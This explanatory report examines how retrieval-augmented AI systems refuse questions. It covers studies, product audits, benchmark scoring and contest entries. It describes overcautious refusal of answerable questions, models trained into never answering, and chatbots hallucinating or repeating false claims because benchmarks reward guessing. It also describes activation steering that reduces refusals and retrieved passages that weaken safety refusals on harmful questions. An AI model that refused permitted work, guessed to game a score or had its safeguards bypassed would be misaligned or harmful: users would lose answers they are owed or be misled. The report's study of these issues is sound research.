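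The study also describes a way to reduce refusals without retraining the model. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for harmless questions that the model answered, then subtracted the average for harmless questions that it refused. Adding a multiple of this difference to the activations while the model writes its response pushes it towards answering. This "steering" reduced refusals of harmless questions from 53.4% to 4.3% for Llama and from 4.7% to zero for Qwen.

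Those results are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers used part of the test set to choose the steering strength and layer. The main results also cover only harmless questions, so they don't show that a steered model still declines harmful ones. That matters because retrieved text can weaken safety refusals as well as trigger them. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, found that Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 6.4% of harmful questions without passages and 41.3% when a passage contained the answer.

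### When search makes models less willing to refuse

Retrieval can also lead a model to answer questions it should refuse. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* compared nine models with and without a search tool on 1,188 questions. Half were unanswerable because nobody knows the answer, the question has a false premise, or it leaves out necessary details. The study matched these with answerable questions of similar length and subject. For example, it paired "How many eggs do tigers lay?" with a question about how many cubs a tiger gives birth to.

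With search, average accuracy on answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, while correct abstentions on unanswerable ones fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. The study reports these as relative changes of 24.0% and 12.8%. One small model, Hermes3-3B, accounts for much of the drop in correct abstentions, with its rate falling from 60.8% to 27.5%. The rate for the other eight models fell by only 2.5 points on average, and Kimi-K2 improved slightly. The evidence that search helps models answer is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it stops them refusing.

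Whether a system refuses depends a good deal on what its search results contain. Six models abstained on only 16–20% of unanswerable questions when all the relevant evidence pointed towards an answer, but on 89–99% when it all indicated that the question had no answer. The latter case is rare, because people write down what they know far more often than what nobody knows. Only 13–22% of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions contained any indication that the question had no answer.

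This also helps reconcile the study with the one by Zhou and colleagues. A model can give up when the passages clearly don't help, but is more likely to answer when they seem to support an answer. Consistent with this, models abstained correctly more often when they searched a noisy collection of web text (50.1%) than when they searched the live web (46.5%), where plausible material on almost any subject is easy to find.

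### Which error is more common in recent models?

Missed refusals are more common than needless ones when models run their own searches and the question itself is faulty. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, the nine models with search failed to abstain on 47–73% of the unanswerable questions and failed to answer 27–46% of the answerable ones correctly. Even if all of those incorrect responses to answerable questions had been refusals, each model would still have had more missed refusals than needless ones. Muhamed and colleagues likewise found more missed refusals when models read several documents instead of one.

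Newer models have the same weakness. Across the ten models that Xie and colleagues tested in 2026, adding search reversed 20–67% of the correct refusals made without it, and turned only 4–17% of the other responses into correct refusals.

Unnecessary refusals can become the more common error when a developer supplies the passages and tells the model to use nothing else. In the study of prompted abstention, the three small models answered 0.3% of questions when the passages lacked the answer, but refused 20.7% when the passages contained it. A company assistant is closer to this case than to an agent searching the web, because its users mostly ask sensible questions that the company handbook may or may not cover.

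Larger models given documents differ in which error they make more often. On Mazur's leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.1 mostly erred by refusing questions the documents answered, while o3 mostly erred by answering questions they didn't. It is unclear how often the newest models refuse needlessly, because HopRefusalBench tests them only on unanswerable questions.

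## What have audits of public products found?

Outsiders can count how many questions a public product declines, but they can't easily tell which refusals were needless because they usually can't see what is in a commercial product's index. A 2025 study of news assistants comes closest to giving an over-refusal rate, and it found hardly any refusals.

### Legal research tools

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three products that answer lawyers' questions from legal databases: LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI, and Thomson Reuters's Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. They registered their 202 questions in advance to avoid accusations of choosing ones the tools got wrong. Of these, 80 were general research questions, 70 depended on a particular court or a recent change in the law, 30 were about simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 rested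 on a false premise.

The researchers entered the questions by hand in spring 2024 and sorted the responses into three groups:

- An *accurate* response is correct and cites valid sources for its main claims.
- A *hallucinated* response contains a false statement or cites a source that doesn't support it.
- An *incomplete* response either declines to answer, goes off topic, or is correct but cites nothing.

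A fourth rater, using only the written criteria, agreed with the original labels on 85% of a sample of 48 responses. The last column of the table is calculated from the published rates.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | about 45% |

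Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on half as many questions as Westlaw, but it also gave half as many accurate answers. Almost half of each tool's complete answers were hallucinations, so Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated less mainly because it gave fewer complete answers. Per 100 questions, a lawyer who switched from it to Westlaw would get 22 more accurate responses, 16 more hallucinated ones and 37 fewer incomplete ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a hallucinated response is than an incomplete one.

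Lexis+ AI had the same hallucination rate as Ask Practical Law AI but gave more than three times as many accurate answers, which is evidence that a tool doesn't have to decline most questions to keep its hallucination rate down. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI. The length of Westlaw's answers may account for some of its hallucinations, because a single false statement is enough to fail a whole response.

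The published rates give only an upper limit on over-refusal, because "incomplete" combines refusals with correct answers that lack citations. This limit can be calculated for Lexis+ AI and Westlaw, which, according to Magesh and colleagues, could in principle reach every document needed to answer the questions. If every incomplete response had been a refusal of one of the 180 questions without a false premise, the over-refusal rate by the corpus standard would be about 20% for Lexis+ AI and 28% for Westlaw. The true rates must be lower if any of those responses were correct but uncited.

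There is no such ceiling for Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only articles about legal practice by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers. If a user asks who wrote a particular district court opinion in 1994, those articles may well not contain the answer, in which case a refusal would be right. In a statement that Price (2024) reproduces in *AI on Trial*, Thomson Reuters objected that the product was never intended for research into cases and statutes. Magesh and colleagues reply that the company markets the underlying database for general legal research. The objection is a reasonable defence of the refusals but not of the hallucinations, since a tool without the right documents should have declined those questions too.

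The accurate column may also contain refusals. Magesh and colleagues counted a refusal as correct only on false-premise questions, and only if it mentioned that the tool had found no relevant sources. Ask Practical Law AI declined to answer the overwhelming majority of those questions, so up to 22 of its roughly 40 accurate responses could be refusals. A program that always replied "no relevant sources found" would have been marked correct on 11% of all the questions.

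These results describe the products as they were in early 2024. LexisNexis released a second version of its tool soon after the test.

### Ordinary questions about the news

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran a much larger audit of news assistants. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries questioned the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages during May and June 2025. All the broadcasters asked the same 30 core questions, based on what audiences had searched for, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Some added questions about local news.

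The assistants declined only 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%. Journalists graded 2,709 responses to the core questions, excluding refusals, and found at least one significant problem in 45%. Significant problems with sources were the most common, affecting 31% of responses, while 20% had significant problems with accuracy. ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each gave at least one broadcaster a response naming Francis as the current pope, although he had died in April. One of Copilot's responses with this error also gave the date of his death.

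This audit provides almost enough information to calculate an over-refusal rate. The EBU chose core questions on which the broadcasters had published material, and broadcasters that normally block AI assistants from their sites lifted the blocks during the test, so most of the answers were available to the assistants. Even if all 17 refusals had been needless and had concerned core questions, the over-refusal rate would be only about 0.6%. Published material on a subject doesn't always answer the question, and "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" has no agreed answer, but with so few refusals this hardly affects the result.

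The audit had no separate set of questions that the assistants should have declined, so it can't be used to calculate a missed-refusal rate. The assistants do appear to have missed some refusals. A BBC journalist complained that Gemini had filled a gap with explanation when the accurate response was "we don't know". The companion BBC/EBU toolkit for developers lists both an over-confident tone and refusing legitimate news questions as faults.

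### Questions built on false claims

NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, has repeatedly audited chatbots since 2024, using false claims circulating in the news. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), it words some prompts neutrally, some as though the claim were true, and some as a malicious user might to get around a chatbot's safeguards. NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor* sorts the responses into debunks (which refute the claim), misinformation (which repeats it), and non-responses (which do neither, such as "I do not have enough context to make a judgment").

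These prompts don't fit the usual table of answerable and unanswerable questions. One prompt from a 2026 test asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. The question has no true answer, so under the table it would count as unanswerable and a refusal would get full credit. But a user who reads only "I can't answer that" may go on believing that Ukraine did it. The right response is to correct the premise, which is neither a refusal nor an answer to the question asked. NewsGuard therefore counts a non-response as a failure, and calls a chatbot that avoids such prompts an incomplete product.

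Whether refusals count as successes or failures can reverse the impression an audit gives. NewsGuard tested chatbots with 570 prompts about Russian disinformation. The chatbots repeated the false claim 181 times (29 of them with a disclaimer), refused 144 times and debunked the claim 245 times. Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Leading AI chatbots spread Russian disinformation narratives, new research shows* groups the refusals with the debunks, which puts the share of responses without misinformation at 68%. If refusals count as failures, the success rate is 43%.

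NewsGuard's non-response rate is only an upper limit on needless refusals, because a refusal is needless here only if the chatbot could have found the evidence to correct the claim. In 2024 many chatbots declined because the story was newer than their training data, and a chatbot without web search can't debunk such a story. Even with search, the evidence may not exist yet. In its June 2025 audit, NewsGuard (2025) noted that reliable information about breaking news was often scarce or slower to appear than the false claims.

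The monastery prompt comes from a joint test with the American broadcaster NPR. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* that the test put 30 questions based on propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), a chatbot failed if it didn't challenge the false narrative at all, and a search engine failed if the relevant links on its first page offered only false information. The chatbots failed less often. A bare refusal would presumably count as a failure under that definition, so a chatbot couldn't have done well by declining to answer.

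### Did fewer refusals cause more false claims?

NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares ten chatbots in August 2024 and August 2025. Non-responses fell from 31% to 0%, while false claims rose from 18% to 35%. NewsGuard calls this a "structural tradeoff" in which the chatbots gained web search, stopped declining to answer and began repeating what they found on unreliable sites. The EBU report repeats this explanation.

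The table also includes two other editions, from MediaPost's *NewsGuard Launches Monitor To Measure AI-Powered Misinformation* and NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025). The debunk rates for the two Augusts are 100% minus the rates of the other responses. The last column is the sum of false claims and non-responses, which is how NewsGuard defined its "fail rate" in July 2025.

| Edition | False claims | Non-responses | Debunks | Fail rate |
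|---|---|---|---|---|
| First edition (2024) | 30% | 29% | 41% | 59% |
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 49% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% | 25% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% |

The two August editions are consistent with NewsGuard's explanation but can't establish it. Debunks also rose, from 51% to 65%, so the chatbots gave more corrections as well as more falsehoods. By the July definition, the fail rate fell over the year from 49% to 35%. In its press release, NewsGuard (2025) nevertheless announced that the average fail rate had doubled, which is true only of the false claims.

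The July 2025 edition is the main reason to doubt that the fall in non-responses explains the rise in false claims. By then non-responses had dropped to 5%, but false claims were at 20%, only two points higher than in August 2024. Nearly all of the increase came in the following month, when non-responses could fall by at most five more points. False claims had also fallen from 30% in the first edition to 18% in August 2024, while non-responses stayed almost level.

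Such swings more likely occur because NewsGuard chooses new claims for each edition, and some are harder to debunk than others. The first edition had 300 responses from ten chatbots, or ten claims at three wordings each. If two or three of those claims are unusually convincing, or so new that nobody has refuted them, every chatbot's rate can rise at once.

Results for individual chatbots don't establish whether there is a trade-off between declining to answer and repeating false claims. Euronews (2025) reports that Perplexity repeated no false claims in August 2024 but did so in 46% of its responses a year later, while Mistral's Le Chat stayed at 37% and Anthropic's Claude at 10%. With 30 responses per chatbot, 10% is three responses. If the trade-off is real, the chatbots that declined most in 2024 should show the largest increases in false claims, so each chatbot's non-response rate for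 that year would help test it.

By contrast, the BBC's own figures in the EBU report show that refusals and errors can fall together. When the BBC tested the same four assistants in December 2024, they refused 13 questions, 12 of which were put to Gemini. In the 2025 round they refused one. Over the same period, the share of responses with significant problems fell from 51% to 37%, and Gemini's share with significant accuracy problems fell from 46% to 25%. The first round's figures left out refusals, but there were too few to explain the drop. If all 13 had been bad answers instead, the earlier overall figure would have been 53%. The comparison is imperfect because the BBC used paid versions of some assistants in the first round, and the second round had fewer questions about fast-moving stories.

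There may still be a trade-off, because a chatbot that stops declining difficult prompts will probably get some of them wrong, and unreliable search results could make that worse. To measure the effect, an auditor would have to test the same model on the same claims with and without permission to decline, and vary web search separately.

False claims have remained common since the chatbots stopped declining to answer. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found a rate of just over 28% across 11 chatbots in January 2026.

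### Source identification and public information

In 2025 the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, tested how well AI search tools identify the sources of news, using 200 queries per tool. Only ChatGPT Search answered every query, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026). It was completely right on 28% and completely wrong on 57%. Perplexity had the lowest error rate, at 37%.

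A reader would also need Perplexity's refusal count to know whether it was better at finding sources or declined more often. Even that count wouldn't directly give an over-refusal rate, because many publishers block AI tools from their sites. Every news excerpt has a source, so an answer always exists, but a tool that can't open the article is right to decline by the passage standard. The user could still find the article with an ordinary search. The EBU avoided this problem by having broadcasters lift their blocks.

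Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has begun a similar audit of public information. For its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and graded responses to 22 of the questions, on subjects including voter ID and asylum support. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the core misinformation around the more sensitive subjects. But some answers presented outdated rules as current, or rules from one part of the UK as applying everywhere.

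Full Fact grades factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. None of these measures how often a chatbot answers, and a chatbot can earn credit for transparency by acknowledging its limitations. But Full Fact has written a benchmark answer to every question, so it could count the questions a chatbot declined and report an over-refusal rate from the same responses. Repeating the questions daily would help show which refusals were needless. If a chatbot declines a question on Sunday and answers it correctly on Monday from a page that was already online on Sunday, it could probably have answered the first time.

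## How much should a system refuse?

The right amount of refusing depends on what a wrong answer costs compared with what a right one is worth. Suppose a correct answer scores +1, a wrong one −*c* and a refusal 0. If a system has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score from answering is:

*p* − *c*(1 − *p*)

Refusing scores 0, so the system should answer when this expression is positive:

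answer when *p* > *c* / (1 + *c*)

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, *c* is 1 and the system should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. When *c* is 4, it should answer only if it has at least an 80% chance of being right, and when *c* is 9, at least a 90% chance.

Refusals have a cost too, because the user still has to find the answer somewhere else. If each refusal costs *r*, answering is better when *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) is greater than −*r*:

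answer when *p* > (*c* − *r*) / (1 + *c*)

With *c* at 4 and *r* at 0.5, the threshold falls from 80% to 70%. If a refusal carries the same penalty as a wrong answer, the threshold is zero and the system should always answer.

### Choosing between Systems A and B

If supported answers count as right, System A scores 190 − 10*c* over the 1,000 questions and System B scores 610 − 110*c*. System B scores higher when *c* is below 4.2. It gives 520 more answers than System A, of which 420 (81%) are supported. These extra answers raise the score only if the threshold is below 81%, which is equivalent to *c* being below 4.2.

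Subtracting 0.25 points for each over-refusal lowers System A's score by 126 points and System B's by 10, and raises the break-even value of *c* to about 5.4.

At a shop's helpdesk, a wrong answer about whether a jacket comes in green might lead to a return and a second call. If *c* is about 1, System B scores 500 and System A scores 180. For a tool that tells nurses what dose of a drug to give, a wrong answer could injure someone. If *c* is 50, System A scores −310 and System B −4,890, so a tool that refused everything would beat both with a score of 0. System A is better than refusing everything only when *c* is below 19.

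The dosage tool's refusals may also cause harm. If a nurse can ring a pharmacist, a refusal causes a delay of a few minutes. In an emergency with no pharmacist available, the harm could be much greater, and setting *r* to 5 lowers the threshold from 98% to 88%.

A developer can estimate both penalties in a common unit such as time. Suppose a right answer from the company assistant saves an employee 10 minutes, a wrong one wastes 45 and a refusal wastes 2. Then *c* is 4.5 and *r* is 0.2. If the developer ignores the two minutes lost to each refusal, System A scores 145 points and System B scores 115. Including them puts System B ahead, because System A refuses more often.

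### The price of a wrong answer in CRAG

Every benchmark that adds up scores assigns weights to wrong answers and refusals, even if its designers never chose them. Trust-Score does so indirectly, through its averages. *CRAG* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) states its weights explicitly. This benchmark from Meta has 4,409 questions on finance, sport, music, films and general topics. Human graders give 1 point for a perfect answer, 0.5 for a useful one with minor errors, 0 for a missing one and −1 for an incorrect one. The automatic version uses only 1, 0 and −1.

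These scores set *c* at 1 and *r* at 0, so a system gains by answering whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. *TIAR* (2026), a paper on training models with the same three scores, derives the same threshold and notes that it does not change with the difficulty of the questions.

Under this scoring, a system can get more questions right and still score lower. GPT-4 Turbo without any retrieved text answered 33.5% of questions correctly and 13.5% wrongly, for a score of 20.0. With 50 web pages per question and access to databases, it answered 43.6% correctly and 30.1% wrongly, and its score fell to 13.4. Only about 38% of the additional answers were right, below the 50% needed to keep the score from falling.

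The penalty for a wrong answer also determined which of two commercial products ranked higher. ChatGPT Plus scored 41.5 and Meta's own assistant 41.4, although ChatGPT Plus left 1.9% of questions unanswered and Meta's assistant left 21.8%. With any penalty above about 1.01, Meta's assistant would have scored higher.

### Did the KDD Cup leaders refuse heavily?

Meta used CRAG for a challenge at the 2024 KDD Cup, an annual data-mining contest, and used a successor that includes photographs in 2025. Several leading entries refused a large share of the questions.

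*Revisiting the Solution of Meta KDD Cup 2024* (Ouyang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the system that came second in two of the three 2024 tasks. The system replaced answers with "I don't know" for whole categories of question, including fast-changing facts about films and music, and calculations such as averages. The winners of the 2025 contest trained a small Llama model that could read images. *CRAG-MM* (2025), the paper on that contest's benchmark, compares one winning entry with a plain RAG system built on the same model and with commercial products.

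| System | Correct | Wrong | Unanswered | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues, five web pages | 30.0% | 18.2% | 51.9% | 11.8 |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 50 web pages and databases | 48.2% | 16.6% | 35.2% | 31.7 |
| 2025 plain Llama system | 35.3% | 43.9% | 20.8% | −8.6 |
| 2025 winning team | 29.3% | 9.6% | 61.2% | 19.7 |
| 2025 Gemini product | 58.2% | 38.7% | 3.1% | 19.5 |
| 2025 GPT-5 product | 62.7% | 30.5% | 6.8% | 32.2 |

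The 2025 winning team answered fewer questions correctly than the plain system but scored 28 points more, because it gave far fewer wrong answers. Its score matched that of the Gemini product, which gave twice as many correct answers and four times as many wrong ones. If the penalty for a wrong answer had been slightly more than 1.6 points instead of 1, the winning team would have beaten the GPT-5 product too. The comparison is rough, because the winning team's figures come from a private set of questions and the others from a public one.

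Some of these refusals were correct, since the contests deliberately included questions that the supplied material didn't answer. But Yang and colleagues estimate that the top five search results contain the answer to about 69% of the 2024 questions. The contest drew its five pages at random from the top ten, so those pages may have answered a smaller share. Even so, a system that refused 52% of the questions probably refused many it could have answered.

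Xia, Chen and Gao (2024), whose team won all three tasks in the 2024 Meta KDD Cup, don't give their system's refusal rate in *Winning Solution For Meta KDD Cup' 24*. They do report that a prompt permitting "I don't know" turned some correct answers into refusals, so they fine-tuned the model to refuse only when it had answered wrongly and the retrieved text was irrelevant to the correct answer. *KERAG* (2025) reports that the winning 2024 systems answered 40–65% of questions correctly and about 20% wrongly, which means they left roughly 15–40% unanswered.

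The scoring shaped the 2025 entries. In *DB3 Team's Solution For Meta KDD Cup' 25*, Xia, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain that they trained their model to refuse because wrong answers were penalized. One strategy they describe is to block all answers in any subject area where no version of the model can achieve a positive score. This is sensible under the contest's scoring, but a user with an easy question in that area would get no answer.

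Ouyang and colleagues themselves criticise the scoring because a system that always replies "I don't know" gets a satisfactory score. Such a system would score 0, while their two baselines scored about −7.

### Kalai and colleagues on guessing

Most benchmarks for language models have the opposite problem, because they don't penalize wrong answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is one reason models make things up. If a correct answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, then *c* is zero, and any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than a refusal. A model that always guesses when unsure will therefore outrank an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty, and developers who train for high rankings will end up with models that guess.

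"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reports that nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examined gave no credit for "I don't know". It adds that retrieval doesn't remove the incentive to guess, since a system still gains by guessing whenever its search fails to find a convincing answer.

Their remedy is to state a confidence target *t* in each question's instructions and subtract *t* / (1 − *t*) points for a mistake, which is the threshold rule in reverse. A target of 50% gives a penalty of 1, 75% gives 3 and 90% gives 9. If no target is stated, developers have to guess how cautious the model should be, and no imperfect model can be best at every penalty. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) repeat the case against accuracy-based rankings in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature*.

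In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) put 1,000 factual questions to three commercial RAG products, three times each. The products shared a set of documents that contained the answers to 982 of the questions but not to the other 18. The penalised scores counted any answer to one of those 18 as wrong, even if it was true. The over-refusal rates in the table are calculated from the published counts.

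| Product | Accuracy | Over-refusal rate | Missed-refusal rate | Score, *c* = 1 | Score, *c* = 4 | Score, *c* = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 96.8% | under 0.2% | 98.1% | 0.916 | 0.793 | 0.588 |
| OpenAI | 94.8% | 1.9% | 22.2% | 0.925 | 0.862 | 0.757 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | 9.8% | 16.7% | 0.840 | 0.767 | 0.645 |

Gemini had the highest accuracy because it answered almost everything, including nearly all the questions that the documents didn't cover. OpenAI's product overtook it once the score penalized wrong answers. CustomGPT.ai overtook Gemini only when the penalty, *c*, passed about 5.6, because it also refused almost a tenth of the answerable questions. About nine in ten of those refusals came after its search returned no sources.

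CustomGPT.ai employs do Rosario and colleagues, though its product came last at the penalty they chose, *c* = 4. The prompts also differed, since only the other two products had instructions on how to decline.

### When a harsh penalty rewards silence

The penalty for mistakes, *c*, can also be set too high. As *c* grows, the threshold approaches 100%, and a system that can't reach it scores best by never answering.

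A large enough penalty for wrong answers can train a model to stop answering. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes a small Qwen model trained on school maths problems, with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong answer. The model began with 70.1% accuracy, so answering broke even with "I don't know" at a penalty of 2.34. Below that penalty it kept answering. At 1.25 times the break-even penalty it still answered 94% of problems, because training soon raised its accuracy above the 75% it needed to break even. At four times the break-even penalty it needed 90%, but its accuracy reached only 80% in one run and 77% in another, and it stopped answering within 80 training steps.

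*Abstention as an Action* (2026), a theoretical paper on this kind of collapse, presents its results as a caveat to the proposal by Kalai and colleagues. A penalty that is sensible for ranking finished models may be too harsh for training a model that is only beginning to learn.

Penalizing needless refusals helps keep a model from refusing too often. In *Abstain-R1* (2026), a model trained without this penalty did best at refusing unanswerable questions, but it also refused many more answerable ones, and its accuracy on them dropped sharply. A penalty of 1 point gave higher accuracy and fewer needless refusals than a penalty of 0.5, and the model still did well on unanswerable questions. Like the over-refusal rate, this penalty requires labels showing which questions are answerable.

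Telling a model the penalty for a wrong answer may have little effect on how often it refuses. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) reports a test of 11 leading models on questions in maths, medicine and science, with stated penalties of 1, 5, 25 and 100 points for a wrong answer. The models almost never abstained at any penalty, and their error rates barely changed. Newer models may respond better, and these questions came without documents. But a developer who writes "wrong answers are heavily penalised" in a prompt should check that the refusal rate changes.

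### Error rate against answer rate

A confidence cut-off controls refusals more directly. Raising it lowers the answer rate and, if the confidence scores help predict which answers are correct, the error rate among the remaining answers. Plotting the error rate against the answer rate for every cut-off gives a risk–coverage curve, which would be flat if the scores were unrelated to correctness.

Suppose System B's developer ranks its 720 answers by confidence and finds the following:

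| Answers given | Supported | Unsupported | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 most confident | 198 | 2 | 1.0% |
| 450 most confident | 423 | 27 | 6.0% |
| All 720 | 610 | 110 | 15.3% |

When System B gives only 200 answers, as System A does, it makes 2 errors to System A's 10, so System B is the better system. Its original error rate was higher (15.3%, against 5.0% for System A) only because its cut-off was lower. The original rates are one point from each system's curve, and comparing them confused how good each system was with how cautious its developer had made it.

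Two curves can also cross, so that one system is better when both answer a fifth of the questions and the other is better when both answer most of them. An average over the whole curve would hide this and would include answer rates that no product will use. Developers should compare systems over the range of answer rates they might choose.

The penalty for a mistake, *c*, then determines which point on the curve to use. Moving from 450 answers to 720 adds 187 supported answers and 83 unsupported ones, which is worthwhile if *c* is below about 2.3. Moving from 200 to 450 is worthwhile if *c* is below 9. Of the three cut-offs, the shop helpdesk should therefore use the one that gives all 720 answers, and the dosage tool should use the one that gives 200. With *c* at 50, System B scores 98 points when it gives 200 answers and −4,890 when it gives all 720. Two errors in 200 answers are too few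 to estimate the error rate reliably enough for a medical product, so the developer would need a much larger test.

### Combining confidence with sufficient context

Joren and colleagues tested whether checking the retrieved passages could improve such a curve. The models often answered correctly even when the passages lacked enough information, so refusing in all those cases would have blocked many correct answers. The researchers combined two signals instead.

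The first signal was the model's confidence in its own answer. For an open model, they sampled 20 answers to each question and asked the model five times whether its answer was correct. That would have been too expensive with commercial models, so they asked those for their two most likely answers and a probability for each. The second signal was a yes-or-no rating from FLAMe, the smaller rating model, of whether the passages were sufficient.

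A logistic regression, a simple statistical model, combined the two signals to predict whether an answer would be wrong. The system withheld answers whose predicted risk was above a cut-off. Because this method didn't change the generator, a developer could move the cut-off for a different use without retraining.

The researchers compared this method with confidence alone at the same answer rates, using Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemma 2 27B and OpenAI's GPT-4o. Accuracy among the answers given rose by 2–10% overall. The biggest gain, more than 10%, was for Gemma on HotpotQA when it answered only the questions it was most likely to get right. Gemini gained more than 5% on HotpotQA when it answered about 70% of the questions.

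Gemma gained nothing from the sufficiency rating on MuSiQue, where it was right only 18.4% of the time and the regression gave the rating no weight. The researchers suggest that confidence alone identified most of the errors. A refusal method can only choose which of a model's answers to keep, so it can't do much for a model that is usually wrong.

These models date from 2024, and the experiment measured whether answers were correct, not whether the passages supported them. For an assistant that must answer from a handbook, a developer could fit the same regression to labels that record whether the passages support each answer. If the predicted probabilities were accurate on new questions, the developer could set the cut-off directly from the cost formula.

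### How users respond to refusals

There is little direct evidence on how people react when a RAG system refuses. The penalties in benchmark scoring are mostly based on assumptions. Yang and colleagues penalise wrong answers more than missing ones because they expect wrong answers to damage users' trust more, but they don't measure trust. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty would reflect real harm, but consider it impractical because the harm varies with the problem, the product and the users.

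In its multi-turn test, *CRAG-MM* ends a conversation after two consecutive wrong or missing answers and counts all remaining turns as missing. The rule is meant to imitate users who give up after repeated failures, and it treats refusals and errors as equally discouraging.

On that assumption, refusing more didn't keep conversations going. The 2025 winning team gave wrong answers in 15.4% of turns and the plain Llama system in 42.4%, but 65.9% of the winning team's conversations ended early, compared with 63.7% of the plain system's. For the GPT-5 product, only 26.9% did. The assumption is too harsh on the winning team if real users tolerate "I don't know" better than a mistake. If users can't detect mistakes, they would carry on with false information, and the assumption is too lenient on the plain system.

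A developer could learn more by randomly assigning users to a cautious or a permissive cut-off and recording whether they rephrase the question, open the source document, contact a colleague or stop using the assistant. The developer should also check later whether users acted on a wrong answer, since satisfaction ratings alone would be high for wrong answers that users found convincing.

### Alternatives to a flat refusal

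Instead of saying "I don't know", a system that isn't confident enough to answer fully can answer the part it is sure of, ask what the user means, or show the passages it found. When such a fallback is useful, *r* becomes negative, so the system should give fewer direct answers. For example, if showing the passages is worth 0.3 of a correct answer on average and *c* is 4, the threshold for answering rises from 80% to 86%.

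Showing passages should help most when the search has found the right passage but the generator has low confidence in its answer. The employee can then read the parental-leave rule among the five passages. If the search missed the rule and returned five passages about sick pay and holidays, showing them is little better than refusing.

Asking a clarifying question can score even higher than refusing. Suppose an employee asks "How much leave do I get?" and the assistant has a 60% chance of guessing which kind of leave is meant. With *c* at 4, answering immediately has an expected score of −1 and refusing scores 0. If asking "Which kind of leave?" raises the chance of a right answer to 95%, and we subtract 0.1 for the employee's trouble, the expected score is 0.65.

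Common scoring rules give developers little reason to build systems that ask clarifying questions or leave out doubtful details. CRAG counts a clarifying question as a missing answer, so it scores the same as a refusal or a system crash. Its human graders give half a point for a useful answer with minor errors, but its automatic grading has no such category. Kalai and colleagues note that right-or-wrong grading also gives no credit for asking a question or omitting doubtful details.

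Models can learn to give more helpful refusals. *Abstain-R1* trains a model to follow a refusal with a clarification, and also tests prompting with worked examples. This prompting raised Qwen2.5 32B's clarification score on unanswerable questions from 30.7% to 60.1%, but also raised needless refusals of answerable ones from 11.5% to 15.0%. The 7B version's clarification score rose from 2.3% to 36.7% with almost no change in needless refusals, though its accuracy fell by 3.6 points. These scores measure the quality of the text. There is no comparable evidence that a clarification, a partial answer or a list of passages leaves users better informed than a plain refusal.

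The system can also search again, which requires nothing from the user. Joren and colleagues suggest using their sufficiency rating to decide whether to retrieve more passages before answering, but didn't test this.
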